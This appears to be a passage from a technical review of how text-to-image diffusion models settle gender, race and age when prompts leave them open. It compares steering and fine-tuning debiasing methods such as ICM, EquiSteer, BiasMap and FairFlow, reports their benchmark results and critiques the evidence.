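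Zaleska and colleagues argue that this division of labour does not hold for attributes the prompt leaves open. "A photo of a person" has no token for gender, so in their view cross-attention contributes nothing and the starting noise must determine the outcome. By chance, the noise may contain hints of a certain hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another. They propose that self-attention spreads such cues across the image until they form one consistent person.

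A toy picture with two positions shows how this could work. Positive numbers stand for masculine cues and negative ones for feminine cues. The noise gives the hair +2 and the mouth −1. In each round, self-attention adds the average of the two values to each. The first average is 0.5, which gives +2.5 and −0.5. The next is 1, which gives +3.5 and +0.5. Both positions now have masculine values, although the mouth started with a feminine one.

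### Steering only the best layers

Their method, Implicit Choice-Modification (ICM), uses the probes to choose layers as well as directions. It fits a separate probe for each layer and denoising step on activations from about 3,000 generated images, averaged over all image positions. ICM then steers only the two to four self-attention layers with the most accurate probes, starting at step 15. For gender, these layers are at or near the bottleneck, in the U-Net's middle block and the first enlarging stage that has attention.

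The team compared the two kinds of attention by steering the same blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5 after either self-attention or cross-attention. They also fine-tuned each kind of layer by generating images from explicit prompts such as "a face of a young doctor" and training the model to produce those images from "a face of a doctor". The table shows the Fairness Discrepancy (FD) for each edit.

| Edit to Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender FD | Age FD | Race FD |
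|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

The more common gender made up 90% of the people before editing, 76% after steering cross-attention and 56% after steering self-attention. The two edits changed the images by about the same amount, as measured by CLIP-I (0.863 for cross-attention and 0.856 for self-attention), so a difference in strength doesn't obviously explain the gap. Steering cross-attention therefore altered the images, but often without changing the person's gender.

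The choice of layers also mattered in SDXL, which has 70 self-attention layers. The team steered 100 images from "a photo of the USA president" towards Barack Obama.

| Layers steered | Images showing Obama | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Steering every layer worked most often but damaged the images. Steering randomly chosen layers preserved the originals best, partly because it changed fewer of them. Unedited SDXL already draws Obama for some of these prompts, so the 51% may include images that needed no change. This test supports choosing layers by probe accuracy, but it covers only self-attention layers and one man's identity. It doesn't show that self-attention matters more than cross-attention for gender.

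### Whether self-attention makes the choice

The steering results show that directions from self-attention work well. Zaleska and colleagues also claim that self-attention is where the attributes the prompt leaves open are actually determined, which is harder to establish.

One problem is that self-attention and cross-attention in a U-Net block add their outputs, in that order, to the same running sum. A vector added after either layer therefore enters the sum at almost the same point. The two experiments differ mainly in their vectors, which come from probes trained on different activations. Self-attention may simply provide a cleaner gender direction. Adding the self-attention vector after cross-attention would test this.

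ICM compares the two kinds of layer only from step 15, which also puts cross-attention at a disadvantage. *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024) reports that in Stable Diffusion 2.1, skipping cross-attention after the first 10 steps did not affect the final image, while skipping it in the initial steps made a clear difference. Cross-attention may have had most of its effect by step 15, so the comparison provides little evidence about how gender takes shape in the early steps.

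A probe can also miss a bias that is the same in every image. With a fixed prompt, cross-attention uses the same keys and values each time, and only the attention weights vary. If "CEO" pushes every image towards "man" by the same amount, men become more common, but the push doesn't help a probe tell the men from the women. Cross-attention can therefore have a large effect on the gender balance even if probe accuracy is lower after it. High accuracy after self-attention is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes the same general advantage for prompts that state the gender, where the information about gender must have arrived through cross-attention.

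Fine-tuning does not follow the same pattern as steering. Training the self-attention layers worked better than training the cross-attention layers for gender but worse for age and race, and for age the result was more skewed than the unedited model. Neither version came close to balance, so this is weak evidence against the claim, but it shows that the advantage of self-attention depends on the kind of edit. The fine-tuning result in the paper's main comparison is identical to the cross-attention row, although the supplement describes fine-tuning the layers chosen for steering, at least for gender and age.

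Zaleska and colleagues also argue that an attribute such as "man" works differently inside the network when the prompt leaves it open than when the prompt names it. They trained probes to distinguish images from a neutral prompt from images that showed the same attribute because the prompt had named it. Accuracy on new images ranged from 57% for "a sad person" to 89% for "a younger person", with 62% for "a man" and 71% for "a woman", while guessing would score 50%. The activations therefore differ somewhat, but this could be just because the prompts contain different words. Comparing two neutral wordings, such as "a person" and "someone", would show how much of the accuracy comes from wording alone.

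Steering balanced gender about equally well with probes trained on neutral prompts (FD 0.089) and explicit prompts (FD 0.087). The neutral version preserved the original images better, with a CLIP-I of 0.883 against 0.850. ICM's headline gender result, which trails that of DiffLens, matches the row for explicit prompts on all four measures, so it seems to come from the kind of prompt that the paper argues against. For age, some of the "neutral" prompts hinted at the attribute. The model drew too few old people, so the team added prompts such as "a person with gray hair", and the probe may have partly learned hair colour.

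None of these tests examines the proposed mechanism directly. The hypothesis is that cues in different parts of the picture come to agree, but the probes read an average over all positions, which hides any disagreement between the hair and the mouth. A probe trained on single positions could track whether the cues converge over the denoising steps. The team did train probes on ten random patches per image, but used them only for steering, where they balanced gender slightly less well (0.136 against 0.094).

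### EquiSteer

Gaintseva and colleagues use cross-attention because it is where the prompt's words act on particular parts of the image. Their method, EquiSteer, computes gender directions for every cross-attention layer and denoising step from 126 pairs of prompts, such as "a man playing guitar" and "a woman playing guitar". It works in three stages during generation.

The first is a gate that leaves explicit prompts alone. At one chosen layer in the first step, the method takes the dot product of each position's activation with the "male" and "female" directions and keeps the largest value for each. It compares these values with a threshold halfway between the averages for neutral and explicit prompts:

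threshold = (m_neutral + m_explicit) / 2

If either value exceeds its threshold, the generator runs without any edit. Otherwise, EquiSteer draws a gender at random, projects out the existing gender signal and adds the direction for the chosen gender, s:

h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h + αs

The columns of U span the gender directions. The strength α is the average of the largest dot product for explicit prompts at the same layer and step.

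Suppose the "male" value averages 2 for neutral prompts and 6 for prompts that say "male", so the threshold is 4. "A photo of a doctor" scores 3, which is below the threshold, so EquiSteer treats gender as unspecified. If the random draw picks "female", EquiSteer sets the gender coordinate to zero at every position and then adds the "female" direction at the strength typical of "a female doctor". This steers most of the image more strongly than an explicit prompt would, because the highest value at any one position sets the strength for all of them. EquiSteer therefore rescales the activations to their original length.

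The team tested eight occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL and SANA, a diffusion transformer that keeps separate self-attention and cross-attention layers. They measured gender bias with a parity gap, which is |p − 0.5| averaged over occupations, where p is the share of one gender. The largest drop was 87%, in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the gap fell from 0.403 to 0.051 and the more common gender's average share fell from 90% to 55%. The gap fell from 0.381 to 0.075 in SDXL and from 0.473 to 0.097 in SANA. The share of men among generated nurses, which had resisted the bottleneck vectors of Li and colleagues, rose from 0.7% to 43%.

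Further tests by the same team gave smaller improvements. With the same default threshold but 100 images per occupation instead of 1,000, the gap in Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.253, and chance accounts for only a small part of the difference. Two rechecks of SDXL gave gaps of 0.120 and 0.239. The gate seems to be a major reason for the smaller improvements, since it can misclassify a neutral prompt as explicit and skip the edit. Raising the threshold by 50% reduced the gap in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.128, but prompts requesting a woman then produced one 93% of the time, down from 99%. Doubling the threshold in SANA removed most of the gate's protection, and the generator then produced the requested gender only 56% to 59% of the time.

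### Whether projection works alone

In the toy example of CEOs and nurses, projection removed the prompt's lean but did not determine which gender would appear. An experiment with projection alone would show what a real generator does at that point. The ablation for Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't include one:

| Edit | Gap on neutral prompts | Share of men when the prompt says "male" |
|---|---|---|
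| Addition | 0.165 | at most 88% |
| Projection, then addition | 0.095 | at most 73% |
| Gate, projection, then addition | 0.051 | 99% |

Projection strengthens the effect of the random draw, which brings neutral prompts closer to balance but, without the gate, also overrides many requests for a man. The gate's improvement on neutral prompts in the last row is puzzling, because a gate can only leave some images unedited. Sample size may explain part of this. The gaps for the two versions without a gate are all multiples of 0.01, which suggests 100 images per occupation. With that many images, even a perfectly balanced generator would show an average gap of about 0.04, compared with 0.013 for 1,000 images.

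The closest thing to a test of projection alone involves eyeglasses. Generators often add glasses when a prompt says "no eyeglasses", so Gaintseva and colleagues had no reliable direction for the absence of glasses. For images assigned to "no eyeglasses", they project out the eyeglasses direction and then subtract twice the remaining component along it. But projection has already reduced that component to zero, so the formula as written is equivalent to projection alone.

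This seems to have worked in SDXL. The share of librarians with glasses fell from 94% to 54%, so most of the roughly half of images assigned to "no eyeglasses" must have lost them. In SANA the share rose from 93% to 97%, so either the gate exempted most of these images or projection failed to remove the glasses. The SDXL result may not carry over to gender. Removing glasses leaves an ordinary face, but a generator that has lost the gender signal from one set of layers will still usually draw someone who looks like a man or a woman.

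### Attention overlap

Another study of cross-attention asks where in the picture the words for a group and an occupation have their effect. Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025), in *BIASMAP*, make a heat map for each word by adding up its cross-attention weights over layers, steps and attention heads. The word doesn't need to be in the original prompt, because its key can be compared with the image's queries afterwards. They keep the 30% of pixels with the highest values for "gender" and for an occupation, and measure how much the two regions overlap:

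IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

The name stands for intersection over union. Two unrelated regions of this size would score about 0.18 by chance.

Their method, BiasMap, adjusts the noise estimate at each step to reduce the overlap. They tested it on 20 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, alongside other edits. The middle column below shows the difference between the shares of men and women.

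| Edit | Gender difference | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.363 |
| FairDiffusion, which varies the gender instruction | 0.14 | 0.393 |
| Steering the U-Net bottleneck | 0.09 | 0.312 |
| BiasMap | 0.48 | 0.215 |
| FairDiffusion with BiasMap | 0.16 | 0.189 |

BiasMap brought the overlap close to chance but left most of the gender skew in place, while FairDiffusion removed most of the skew but slightly increased the overlap. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that balanced outputs can hide a bias inside the model.

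However, the overlap probably doesn't measure bias. The prompts ask for "the face of" a doctor or a nurse, and gender is most visible in the face, so attention for the occupation and for "gender" can fall on the same pixels without any stereotype. The measure uses the word "gender", so it can't show whether an occupation leans towards men or women. It doesn't track the size of the skew either. Journalists had an almost even gender split but a high overlap of 0.434, while mechanics were heavily skewed and had the lowest overlap, 0.175. Across all 20 occupations, the correlation between overlap and skew is about −0.3, so the more skewed occupations had, if anything, slightly less overlap.

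To check the measure, the team compared "race" with eight other words and found more overlap for words with similar CLIP vectors, such as "ethnicity". But the keys that produce the heat maps are also computed from CLIP vectors, so words with similar vectors would give similar maps whether or not the measure captures bias.

The pattern across the U-Net also differs from ICM's probe results. For five occupations, overlap was highest in the layers with the finest grid, at 0.35 to 0.48, and fell to between 0.15 and 0.19 at the bottleneck, about chance level. Chakraborty and colleagues take this to mean that the bottleneck partly separates gender from occupation. Yet probes detect gender best in the middle of the network. A layer can hold a lot of information about gender even if the words "gender" and "nurse" draw attention to different parts of the image.

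### How the two findings fit together

The evidence for self-attention concerns why a particular image of a CEO shows a man, while the evidence for cross-attention concerns why most images of a CEO do.

For a fixed prompt, the starting noise determines which images show men, and self-attention is plausibly where the network turns that noise into a coherent person. But the noise comes from the same distribution for every prompt, so it can't explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost always draws a man for a CEO and a woman for a nurse. That difference must come from the prompt, which reaches this model's U-Net only through cross-attention, so cross-attention must influence gender even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Earlier sections showed that text encoders in image generators associate occupations with gender, and *FAIRT2V* (2026) reports the same for 16 occupations in its work on video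 generators.

The toy picture can include both effects. The same noise gives the hair +2 and the mouth −1, but the prompt is now "nurse", and cross-attention subtracts 1 from each position. Self-attention works as before, but starts from +1 and −2. After two rounds the values are −0.5 and −3.5, so the prompt has changed the result, and the picture shows a woman.

Results can be skewed even when the prompt names no occupation. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports that 65% of 10,000 images SDXL generated from the prompt "a photo of a person" showed men. The skew could come from the text encoder, cross-attention, self-attention or other layers.

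The steering results also conflict less than they seem to. Converted to the same scale, the average gap in Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.399 to 0.060 with ICM in self-attention, and from 0.403 to 0.051 with EquiSteer in cross-attention. When ICM was tested in cross-attention, the gap fell only to 0.258, but that test steered a few layers from step 15, whereas EquiSteer edits every cross-attention layer from the first step and sets the strength separately for each. The studies also used different occupations and classifiers. If EquiSteer's recheck, which found a weaker effect, is more accurate, its default version does no better than ICM's cross-attention test, though it still does much better with a higher threshold.

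Good steering results can't show where the choice of attribute arises. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes this point about language models, where researchers often confirm that a component stores a fact by editing that component and checking that the output changes. A successful edit doesn't show that the change had to be made there, or that editing somewhere else wouldn't have worked better.

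Copying activations between runs would be more informative. With one neutral prompt, researchers could take the self-attention outputs from a run that produces a woman, insert them into a run that would have produced a man, and count how often the gender changes. They could repeat this with the cross-attention outputs. To study the skew between occupations, they would keep the starting noise fixed and copy the cross-attention outputs from a "nurse" run into a "CEO" run. Zaleska and colleagues tried something similar in SANA when they gave a single cross-attention layer the prompt "a photo of a woman" while the others received a neutral prompt about a doctor. In their example, this changed the doctor from a man to a woman.

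## Diffusion transformers

Chen and colleagues ran a copying experiment of this kind in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. Both models are MM-DiTs, which have no separate cross-attention layers to copy from and no bottleneck to steer, so the team first had to find which layers matter for gender and race.

### Shared attention

Text and image tokens share the same attention layers, so the attention weights form a single table, which *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) divides into four parts. In the first, image tokens attend to text tokens, as in a U-Net's cross-attention. In the second, image tokens attend to one another, as in its self-attention. In the third, text tokens attend to one another, much as they do in a text encoder. In the fourth, which has no counterpart in a U-Net, text tokens attend to image tokens, so the vectors for "nurse" can change once the unfinished picture starts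 to look like a woman.

The softmax covers the whole sequence, so the weights that an image position gives to the prompt and to the image add up to 1, and more weight on one means less on the other. A U-Net computes the two kinds of attention separately and adds the results.

The arrangement of blocks varies between models, so a layer number from one model means little in another. According to *Chimera* (2026), FLUX.1-dev has 19 blocks with separate text and image streams, followed by 38 with a merged stream, while FLUX.2 has 8 and 48.

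Diffusion transformers lack the bottleneck of a U-Net, but probes can still detect gender in them. Plitsis and colleagues trained probes on the middle block of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, averaging over the image tokens. They used the probes to guide a language model towards neutral-sounding prompts that produce mostly men or mostly women. The share of men rose from 51% to about 70% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 55% to between 61% and 68% in FLUX. Instructing the language model to write biased prompts, without a probe, raised the share further, to 79% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 81% in FLUX. In SDXL, probes on the U-Net bottleneck raised it from 73% to as much as 95%. Limited computing power forced the team to judge each candidate prompt for the transformers from one noisy image instead of ten, so the difference doesn't show that gender is harder to detect in a transformer.

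### Tracing an attribute through the layers

The tracing by Chen and colleagues starts from two prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", and from the same noise. While the generator draws the man, the team replaces the image tokens' output at one layer with the output from the woman's run. They do this only early in generation, for t from 1.0 (pure noise) to 0.7. If that layer carries the difference between the two runs, the new picture should resemble the woman's. Its score is

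C(l) = 1 − LPIPS(patched image, target image)

where LPIPS is a measure of how different two pictures look. The team averaged the scores over pairs for gender and race.

In FLUX.1-dev the scores had sharp peaks at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. In Stable Diffusion 3 the peaks were less distinct, and the team picked the six highest-scoring layers: 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. They call these layers semantic binding hubs. If the numbering in FLUX.1-dev also starts from 0, layer 18 is the last block before the text and image streams merge, which may partly explain its peak.

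The score's weakness is that it compares whole pictures. The copied activations carry pose, clothing and lighting as well as gender, and any of these can bring the result closer to the target. Two runs from the same noise also look alike before any activations are copied, so if the original man were at a distance of 0.40 from the woman, a layer with no influence would still score 0.60. Counting how often the person's apparent gender changes would be a more direct test.

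The prompts also name the attribute, so the tracing finds layers that help carry out a request for a woman. Different layers may determine the gender when the prompt just says "doctor". Zaleska and colleagues found some evidence in U-Nets that activations differ between prompts that name the attribute and prompts that don't, although the different wording could explain this.

### What the hubs might do

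Chen and colleagues propose that early hubs lay out the picture, middle hubs bring in the attribute from the text, and late hubs spread it over the whole image. They base this on two measures of attention. The first is how evenly attention falls across the image:

G = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ / log N

Here Pᵢ is the share of attention that image position i receives, and N is the number of positions. G is 1 when every position receives the same share and 0 when one position receives all the attention. If two of four positions split all the attention equally, G is 0.5.

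The second measure estimates how much an attribute word such as "female" contributes to each image position:

E = √( Σₕ (Aₕ · ‖Vₕ‖)² )

An attention layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. In head h, Aₕ is the weight that the position gives to the word, and Vₕ is the word's value vector. A word with a large Aₕ can still add little if Vₕ is short.

Attention was broad at layer 2 in FLUX.1-dev and at layers 0 and 1 in Stable Diffusion 3, then became more local. The attribute word contributed most at layer 18 in FLUX.1-dev and layer 3 in Stable Diffusion 3. Attention between image positions became broad again, and stronger, around layer 54 in FLUX.1-dev and from layer 19 in Stable Diffusion 3. This last stage resembles the process Zaleska and colleagues proposed, in which self-attention spreads cues until they form one consistent person.

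The account fits some hubs better than others. Layer 26 in FLUX.1-dev had little attention of either kind, and the team can only suggest that the feed-forward parts of later blocks explain that hub's role. The "middle" hub in Stable Diffusion 3 is near the start, at the fourth of 24 blocks. Attention patterns also show only where information could flow. Disabling one stage at a time would show whether each stage affects the layout, the attribute or the consistency of the picture.

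### Feedback from the image to the text

The team also tracked the text features in Stable Diffusion 3 during generation. For each occupation, they ran a neutral prompt, a prompt with the stereotyped attribute and one with its opposite, all from the same noise. The neutral prompt's features soon became more similar to those of the stereotyped prompt. When the team projected the neutral prompt's features onto the line between those of the other two prompts, they moved to the stereotyped side early and stayed there.

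Chen and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop in which the emerging image shifts the text towards the stereotype, and the text then reinforces the image. They reason that without feedback, a neutral prompt should not align strongly with either side. But text encoders already place many occupations closer to one gender, and the generator's blocks could amplify that bias without feedback from the image.

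Steering provides better evidence. When the team edited only the image tokens, the neutral prompt's text features shifted towards the opposite of the stereotype, so the image does influence the text in this model. It is still unclear whether the altered text then changes the picture. One could test this by preventing text tokens from attending to the image and counting the men and women in the resulting pictures.

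*Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew et al., 2026) found that linear probes on the text tokens could detect when a requested object or attribute was missing from the image. Amplifying this signal helped the generator add the missing content. This suggests that text tokens in an MM-DiT pick up information about the image and that changing them can affect it, though the paper doesn't address demographic bias.

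### How FairFlow learns and adds its vectors

FairFlow, the debiasing method that Chen and colleagues built on the tracing, learns one vector cₗ for each hub layer and each target group. Training runs the generator three times on the same noisy image: with a source prompt such as "a male doctor", with the target prompt "a female doctor", and with the source prompt plus the vectors. It then minimises

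L = L_hub + 0.2 · L_out + 0.01 · L_reg

L_hub = average over hubs of ‖ĥₗ − hₗ(target)‖²

L_out = ‖ô − o(target)‖²

L_reg = average over hubs of ‖cₗ‖²

The first term makes the steered image features ĥₗ match those of the target run. The second does the same for the generator's output ô, which in these models is the predicted velocity. The third keeps the vectors short, so they have less room to encode differences in background or lighting. The method uses no classifier or human labels. The team used 30 occupations to find the hubs and train the vectors, then tested them on 100 others.

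During generation, FairFlow adds αcₗ to the image tokens at the hubs, again only for t from 1.0 to 0.7, and rescales the result to its original length. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation stands for gender and the second for everything else. Adding (12, 0) to (0, 5) gives (12, 5), which has length 13, and rescaling it to length 5 gives (4.6, 1.9). Rescaling prevents oversized activations, but a strong push still shrinks the other content, in this case from 5 to 1.9. The strength α was 7 for gender and 5 for race in FLUX.1-dev, and 3 for both in Stable Diffusion 3.

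### Results

The comparison included four other methods. FairDiffusion adds instructions to the prompt, WeakGuidance adds attribute embeddings to the text conditioning, FairImagen projects the prompt embedding, and BiasNeuron fine-tunes selected neurons. The table gives the fairness score F and the average share of the more common gender implied by F.

| Method | FLUX.1-dev: gender F | More common gender | Race F | Stable Diffusion 3: gender F | More common gender | Race F |
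|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 96% | 0.164 | 0.113 | 94% | 0.176 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.244 | 88% | 0.464 | 0.648 | 68% | 0.468 |
| WeakGuidance | 0.486 | 76% | 0.254 | 0.300 | 85% | 0.174 |
| FairImagen | 0.236 | 88% | 0.224 | 0.173 | 91% | 0.218 |
| BiasNeuron | 0.276 | 86% | 0.245 | 0.128 | 94% | 0.160 |
| FairFlow | 0.600 | 70% | 0.489 | 0.597 | 70% | 0.656 |

FairFlow has the best score in three of the four comparisons. FairDiffusion did better on gender in Stable Diffusion 3 but badly damaged the images. It lowered their score on MUSIQ, an automatic quality measure, from 0.749 to 0.484, while FairFlow lowered it only to 0.739. On 50 scenes that were more complex, FairFlow also improved balance and kept more image quality than FairDiffusion. FairFlow added 0.056 seconds per image in Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 3.2 seconds for FairImagen.

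The more common gender still makes up 70% of the people on average, which is a clear skew. Fu and colleagues use five racial groups. If only one of them was above its equal share of 20%, that group's share in FLUX.1-dev would have fallen from 87% to 61%.

How much of the gender skew is due to FairFlow failing depends on how the test assigned groups to the six images for each prompt. The scores appear to be averages over prompts, because a pooled figure of 96% would have to hold across occupations as different as janitors and nurses. If each image's gender was chosen at random with equal odds, the average F would be 0.69 at best, so FairFlow's 0.600 could be close to the best possible result. But the race score for Stable Diffusion 3 suggests that the groups were not chosen at random, because FairFlow scored 0.656 and a random draw among five groups would average about 0.59. If each gender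 was instead assigned to three of the six images, and the vector that agrees with the stereotype always worked, a 70:30 split means that the opposite vector failed about 40% of the time.

FairFlow's score of 0.556 for gender and race combined in FLUX.1-dev is harder to accept, because it is exactly the maximum that six images allow with ten combined groups. To reach it, every prompt would have had to produce six different combinations. Either the team calculated this score differently or the figure is wrong, so it deserves little weight.

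FairImagen's weak results also need some caution. Fu and colleagues reported a gender F of 0.560 in their own test on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 0.173 in the rerun. They used 12 images per prompt, which raises F slightly (a fair coin would score 0.77 instead of 0.69), but not nearly enough to explain the gap. Different settings probably account for much of it. FairFlow's large advantage over FairImagen in one comparison may therefore be small in another. Fu and colleagues also tried naming each group in an equal share of the prompts, which reached 0.732 for gender without editing the network.

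### Whether the choice of layers matters

Chen and colleagues tested other vectors, layers and strengths in Stable Diffusion 3. The last two columns give gender-test scores for how well the image matches the prompt (CLIP) and how good it looks (MUSIQ).

| Edit | Gender F | Race F | CLIP | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.707 | 0.749 |
| Plain difference vectors | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
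| Learned vectors, random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.749 |
| Learned vectors, "bottom" layers | 0.303 | 0.290 | 0.703 | 0.749 |
| FairFlow, low strength | 0.467 | 0.396 | 0.697 | 0.721 |
| FairFlow, default strength | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.696 | 0.739 |
| FairFlow, high strength | 0.621 | 0.598 | 0.685 | 0.656 |

Plain difference vectors, which subtract the source run's activations from the target run's, had no effect on gender. This is surprising, because such vectors work well in the U-Net bottleneck, and Gaintseva and colleagues used them to balance gender in the SANA transformer. Chen and colleagues argue that raw differences pick up irrelevant variation, such as background and lighting. But a lot of irrelevant variation should alter or damage the pictures, and the quality scores hardly changed. The vectors may simply have been too weak at the strength tested. Trying several strengths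 would show whether the problem was the strength or the direction.

Using random layers achieved about two thirds of FairFlow's gain for gender (0.317 out of 0.484) and race (0.330 out of 0.480). Localisation helps, but most of the improvement comes from learning the vectors and adding them, even at random layers. Some of the random layers may also have been hubs. If the team drew six of the 24 blocks without excluding hubs, one or two would be hubs on average.

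The choice of layers may not fully explain even the remaining third. Steering random layers kept image quality closer to that of the originals, which suggests the edit was weaker. At low strength, FairFlow scored about as well as random layers on gender (0.467 against 0.430) and worse on race (0.396 against 0.506), with lower image quality. A fair comparison would increase the strength at random layers until image quality fell as much as it does under FairFlow. It would also use many random sets of layers, since a single set could score unusually well or badly by chance.

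Randomly chosen layers may work because each block adds its output to a running sum, as in a U-Net, so a vector added at one layer is still present at the next.

### Concept vectors in attention heads

*Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes a method that learns a vector for each concept and adds it to attention heads instead of whole blocks, without changing the generator's weights. The paper reports that these heads encode properties almost linearly in transformer-based generators, much as the U-Net bottleneck does. For a U-Net such as SDXL, the method adds the vector to the bottleneck instead. The paper reports much better fairness with little loss of image quality across SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt and FLUX.

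Steering a head is closely related to steering a whole layer. The layer multiplies each head's output x by a matrix W before adding up the heads, so adding v to a head changes the layer's output by a fixed vector:

W(x + v) = Wx + Wv

Vectors learned in heads and in blocks can therefore have similar effects, differing mainly in how precisely they can target a concept. If attributes are nearly linear in these heads, the bottleneck was convenient but not necessary for finding directions.

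*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent support from outside demographics. It uses the attention layers of diffusion transformers to map precisely where a named concept appears in an image, without further training. Locating a concept this way does not control how often it appears.

### Generators built on language models

Many recent generators encode prompts with a full language model instead of CLIP. The developer usually adds a system prompt, which is a fixed set of instructions to describe colours, quantities and composition in detail. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four such generators (Qwen-Image, FLUX.2, SANA 1.5 and OmniGen2) with four that use older text encoders. On 1,024 prompts with ten images each, the newer generators were more skewed on average, and Qwen-Image was the most skewed. The two groups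 also differ in training data and size, so the language model may not be the cause.

The team compared text embeddings with and without the system prompt and found that removing the prompt weakened the association between neutral occupations and gender. They also had the language model turn its internal representation back into words, which often included gendered terms that the user had not written. These descriptions matched the demographics of the images 64% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline, since two unrelated sources that each favoured men 70% of the time would agree in 58% of cases by chance.

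The system prompt has a much smaller effect on the generated images. Removing the prompt lowered the gender bias score only from 0.925 to 0.917 in Qwen-Image and raised it from 0.906 to 0.916 in SANA 1.5. Most of the skew must therefore come from elsewhere, such as the language model's own associations or the image network.

Park and colleagues had more success with FairPro, which has the language model identify stereotypes that might apply to each request and then write a new system prompt for it. The gender score fell to 0.816 in Qwen-Image and 0.771 in SANA 1.5. The score uses three gender categories, so an even split between men and women would score 0.5 instead of 0. If nearly every image showed a man or a woman, the share of the more common gender fell from roughly 95% to 87% in Qwen-Image and from 94% to 84% in SANA 1.5. A fixed instruction to be fair made the overall bias score slightly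 worse in both models.

In some systems, the language model produces the image itself, as a sequence of image tokens that a decoder converts to pixels. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested six of these systems on 50 occupations in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025). The average difference between the shares of men and women ranged from 0.83 for Emu3 (a split of about 92:8) to 0.90 for Janus-Pro (about 95:5), compared with 0.67 for Stable Diffusion (about 84:16).

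Liu and colleagues then asked which part of one such system, VILA-U, causes the skew. A linear probe could accurately predict gender from the image encoder's output for a balanced set of portraits, so the encoder preserves the attribute. The image tokens generated from neutral prompts were distributed most like those from prompts that explicitly named the group that dominated the pictures. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the language model. This conclusion is sound but not very specific, because the language model chooses every image token and the decoder only turns the tokens into pixels. It also doesn't identify which layers or directions are responsible.

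The fix retrains the language model on balanced images and penalises it for preferring one group. It lowered VILA-U's gender difference from 0.89 to 0.25, or from a split of about 94:6 to 62:38. Training the same model to recognise people's gender and race in pictures lowered the difference only to 0.83, so learning to label groups correctly doesn't make the model draw them equally often.

Neither study steers a gender direction inside the language model or the image network. Outside researchers could try this with Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, which have downloadable weights, but not with closed commercial systems such as GPT Image 2 or Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. FairFlow explicitly assumes that the company running the generator applies the method.

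That leaves outsiders to count who appears in the images. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found men in 93.0% of images for male-stereotyped professions, 22.5% for female-stereotyped ones and 68.3% for the rest. The overall share of men ranged from 46.7% to 73.3% across models. Counts like these can show that one model is more balanced than another, but not why, since a hidden instruction, different training data or an edited direction could each produce the same numbers.

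## How far editing reduces biased outputs, and what else it changes

Papers on debiasing tend to use different prompts, classifiers and scores, so their gains are hard to compare. The closest thing to a common test uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 500 images each of a doctor, a firefighter, a nurse and a receptionist. Shi and colleagues ran five methods on it, and Zaleska and colleagues later added ICM, which edits a few self-attention layers. One of the five methods, from *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023), retrains the text encoder instead of editing activations, so it gives some idea of whether steering can match training.

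### The shared test

The table shows the Fairness Discrepancy (FD) for each attribute, along with the average share of the more common gender that the gender FD implies.

| Edit to Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender FD | More common gender | Age FD | Race FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 90% | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Bottleneck vectors of Kwon and colleagues | 0.408 | 79% | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| Bottleneck vectors of Li and colleagues | 0.305 | 72% | 0.052 | 0.175 |
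| Batch guidance of Parihar and colleagues | 0.222 | 66% | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| ICM | 0.087 | 56% | 0.133 | 0.266 |
| Fine-tuned text encoder | 0.050 | 54% | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 53% | 0.049 | 0.401 |

(In the original comparison, the methods of Kwon, Li and Parihar appear as "Latent Editing", "Latent Direction" and "H-Distribution".)

Steering can match fine-tuning at reducing gender bias, with much less computation. The fine-tuning took about 48 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, while fitting ICM's probes takes about 14 minutes on a large CPU server once the training images exist. No method is best on gender, race and age together. Li and colleagues' vectors rank first on race, a close second on age and fifth on gender, while DiffLens ranks first on gender and age but fourth on race.

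Chance could easily explain small differences in the table, such as the gap between 0.046 and 0.050. With 500 independent draws per prompt, even a perfectly balanced generator would average a gender FD of about 0.025. The number of independent draws may also be much smaller, because DiffLens and ICM each pick one group for a whole batch of images. If a batch held ten images, each prompt would involve only 50 draws, and perfect steering would average an FD of about 0.08, close to ICM's score.

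ICM varies its steering strength by task, using 8 for age, 10 for gender and 15 for Black people, and it steers different layers for different groups. If the researchers chose these settings by looking at the four test occupations, the scores make ICM look somewhat better than it is. Shi and colleagues ran every method except ICM, so they may have tuned the older methods less carefully than DiffLens.

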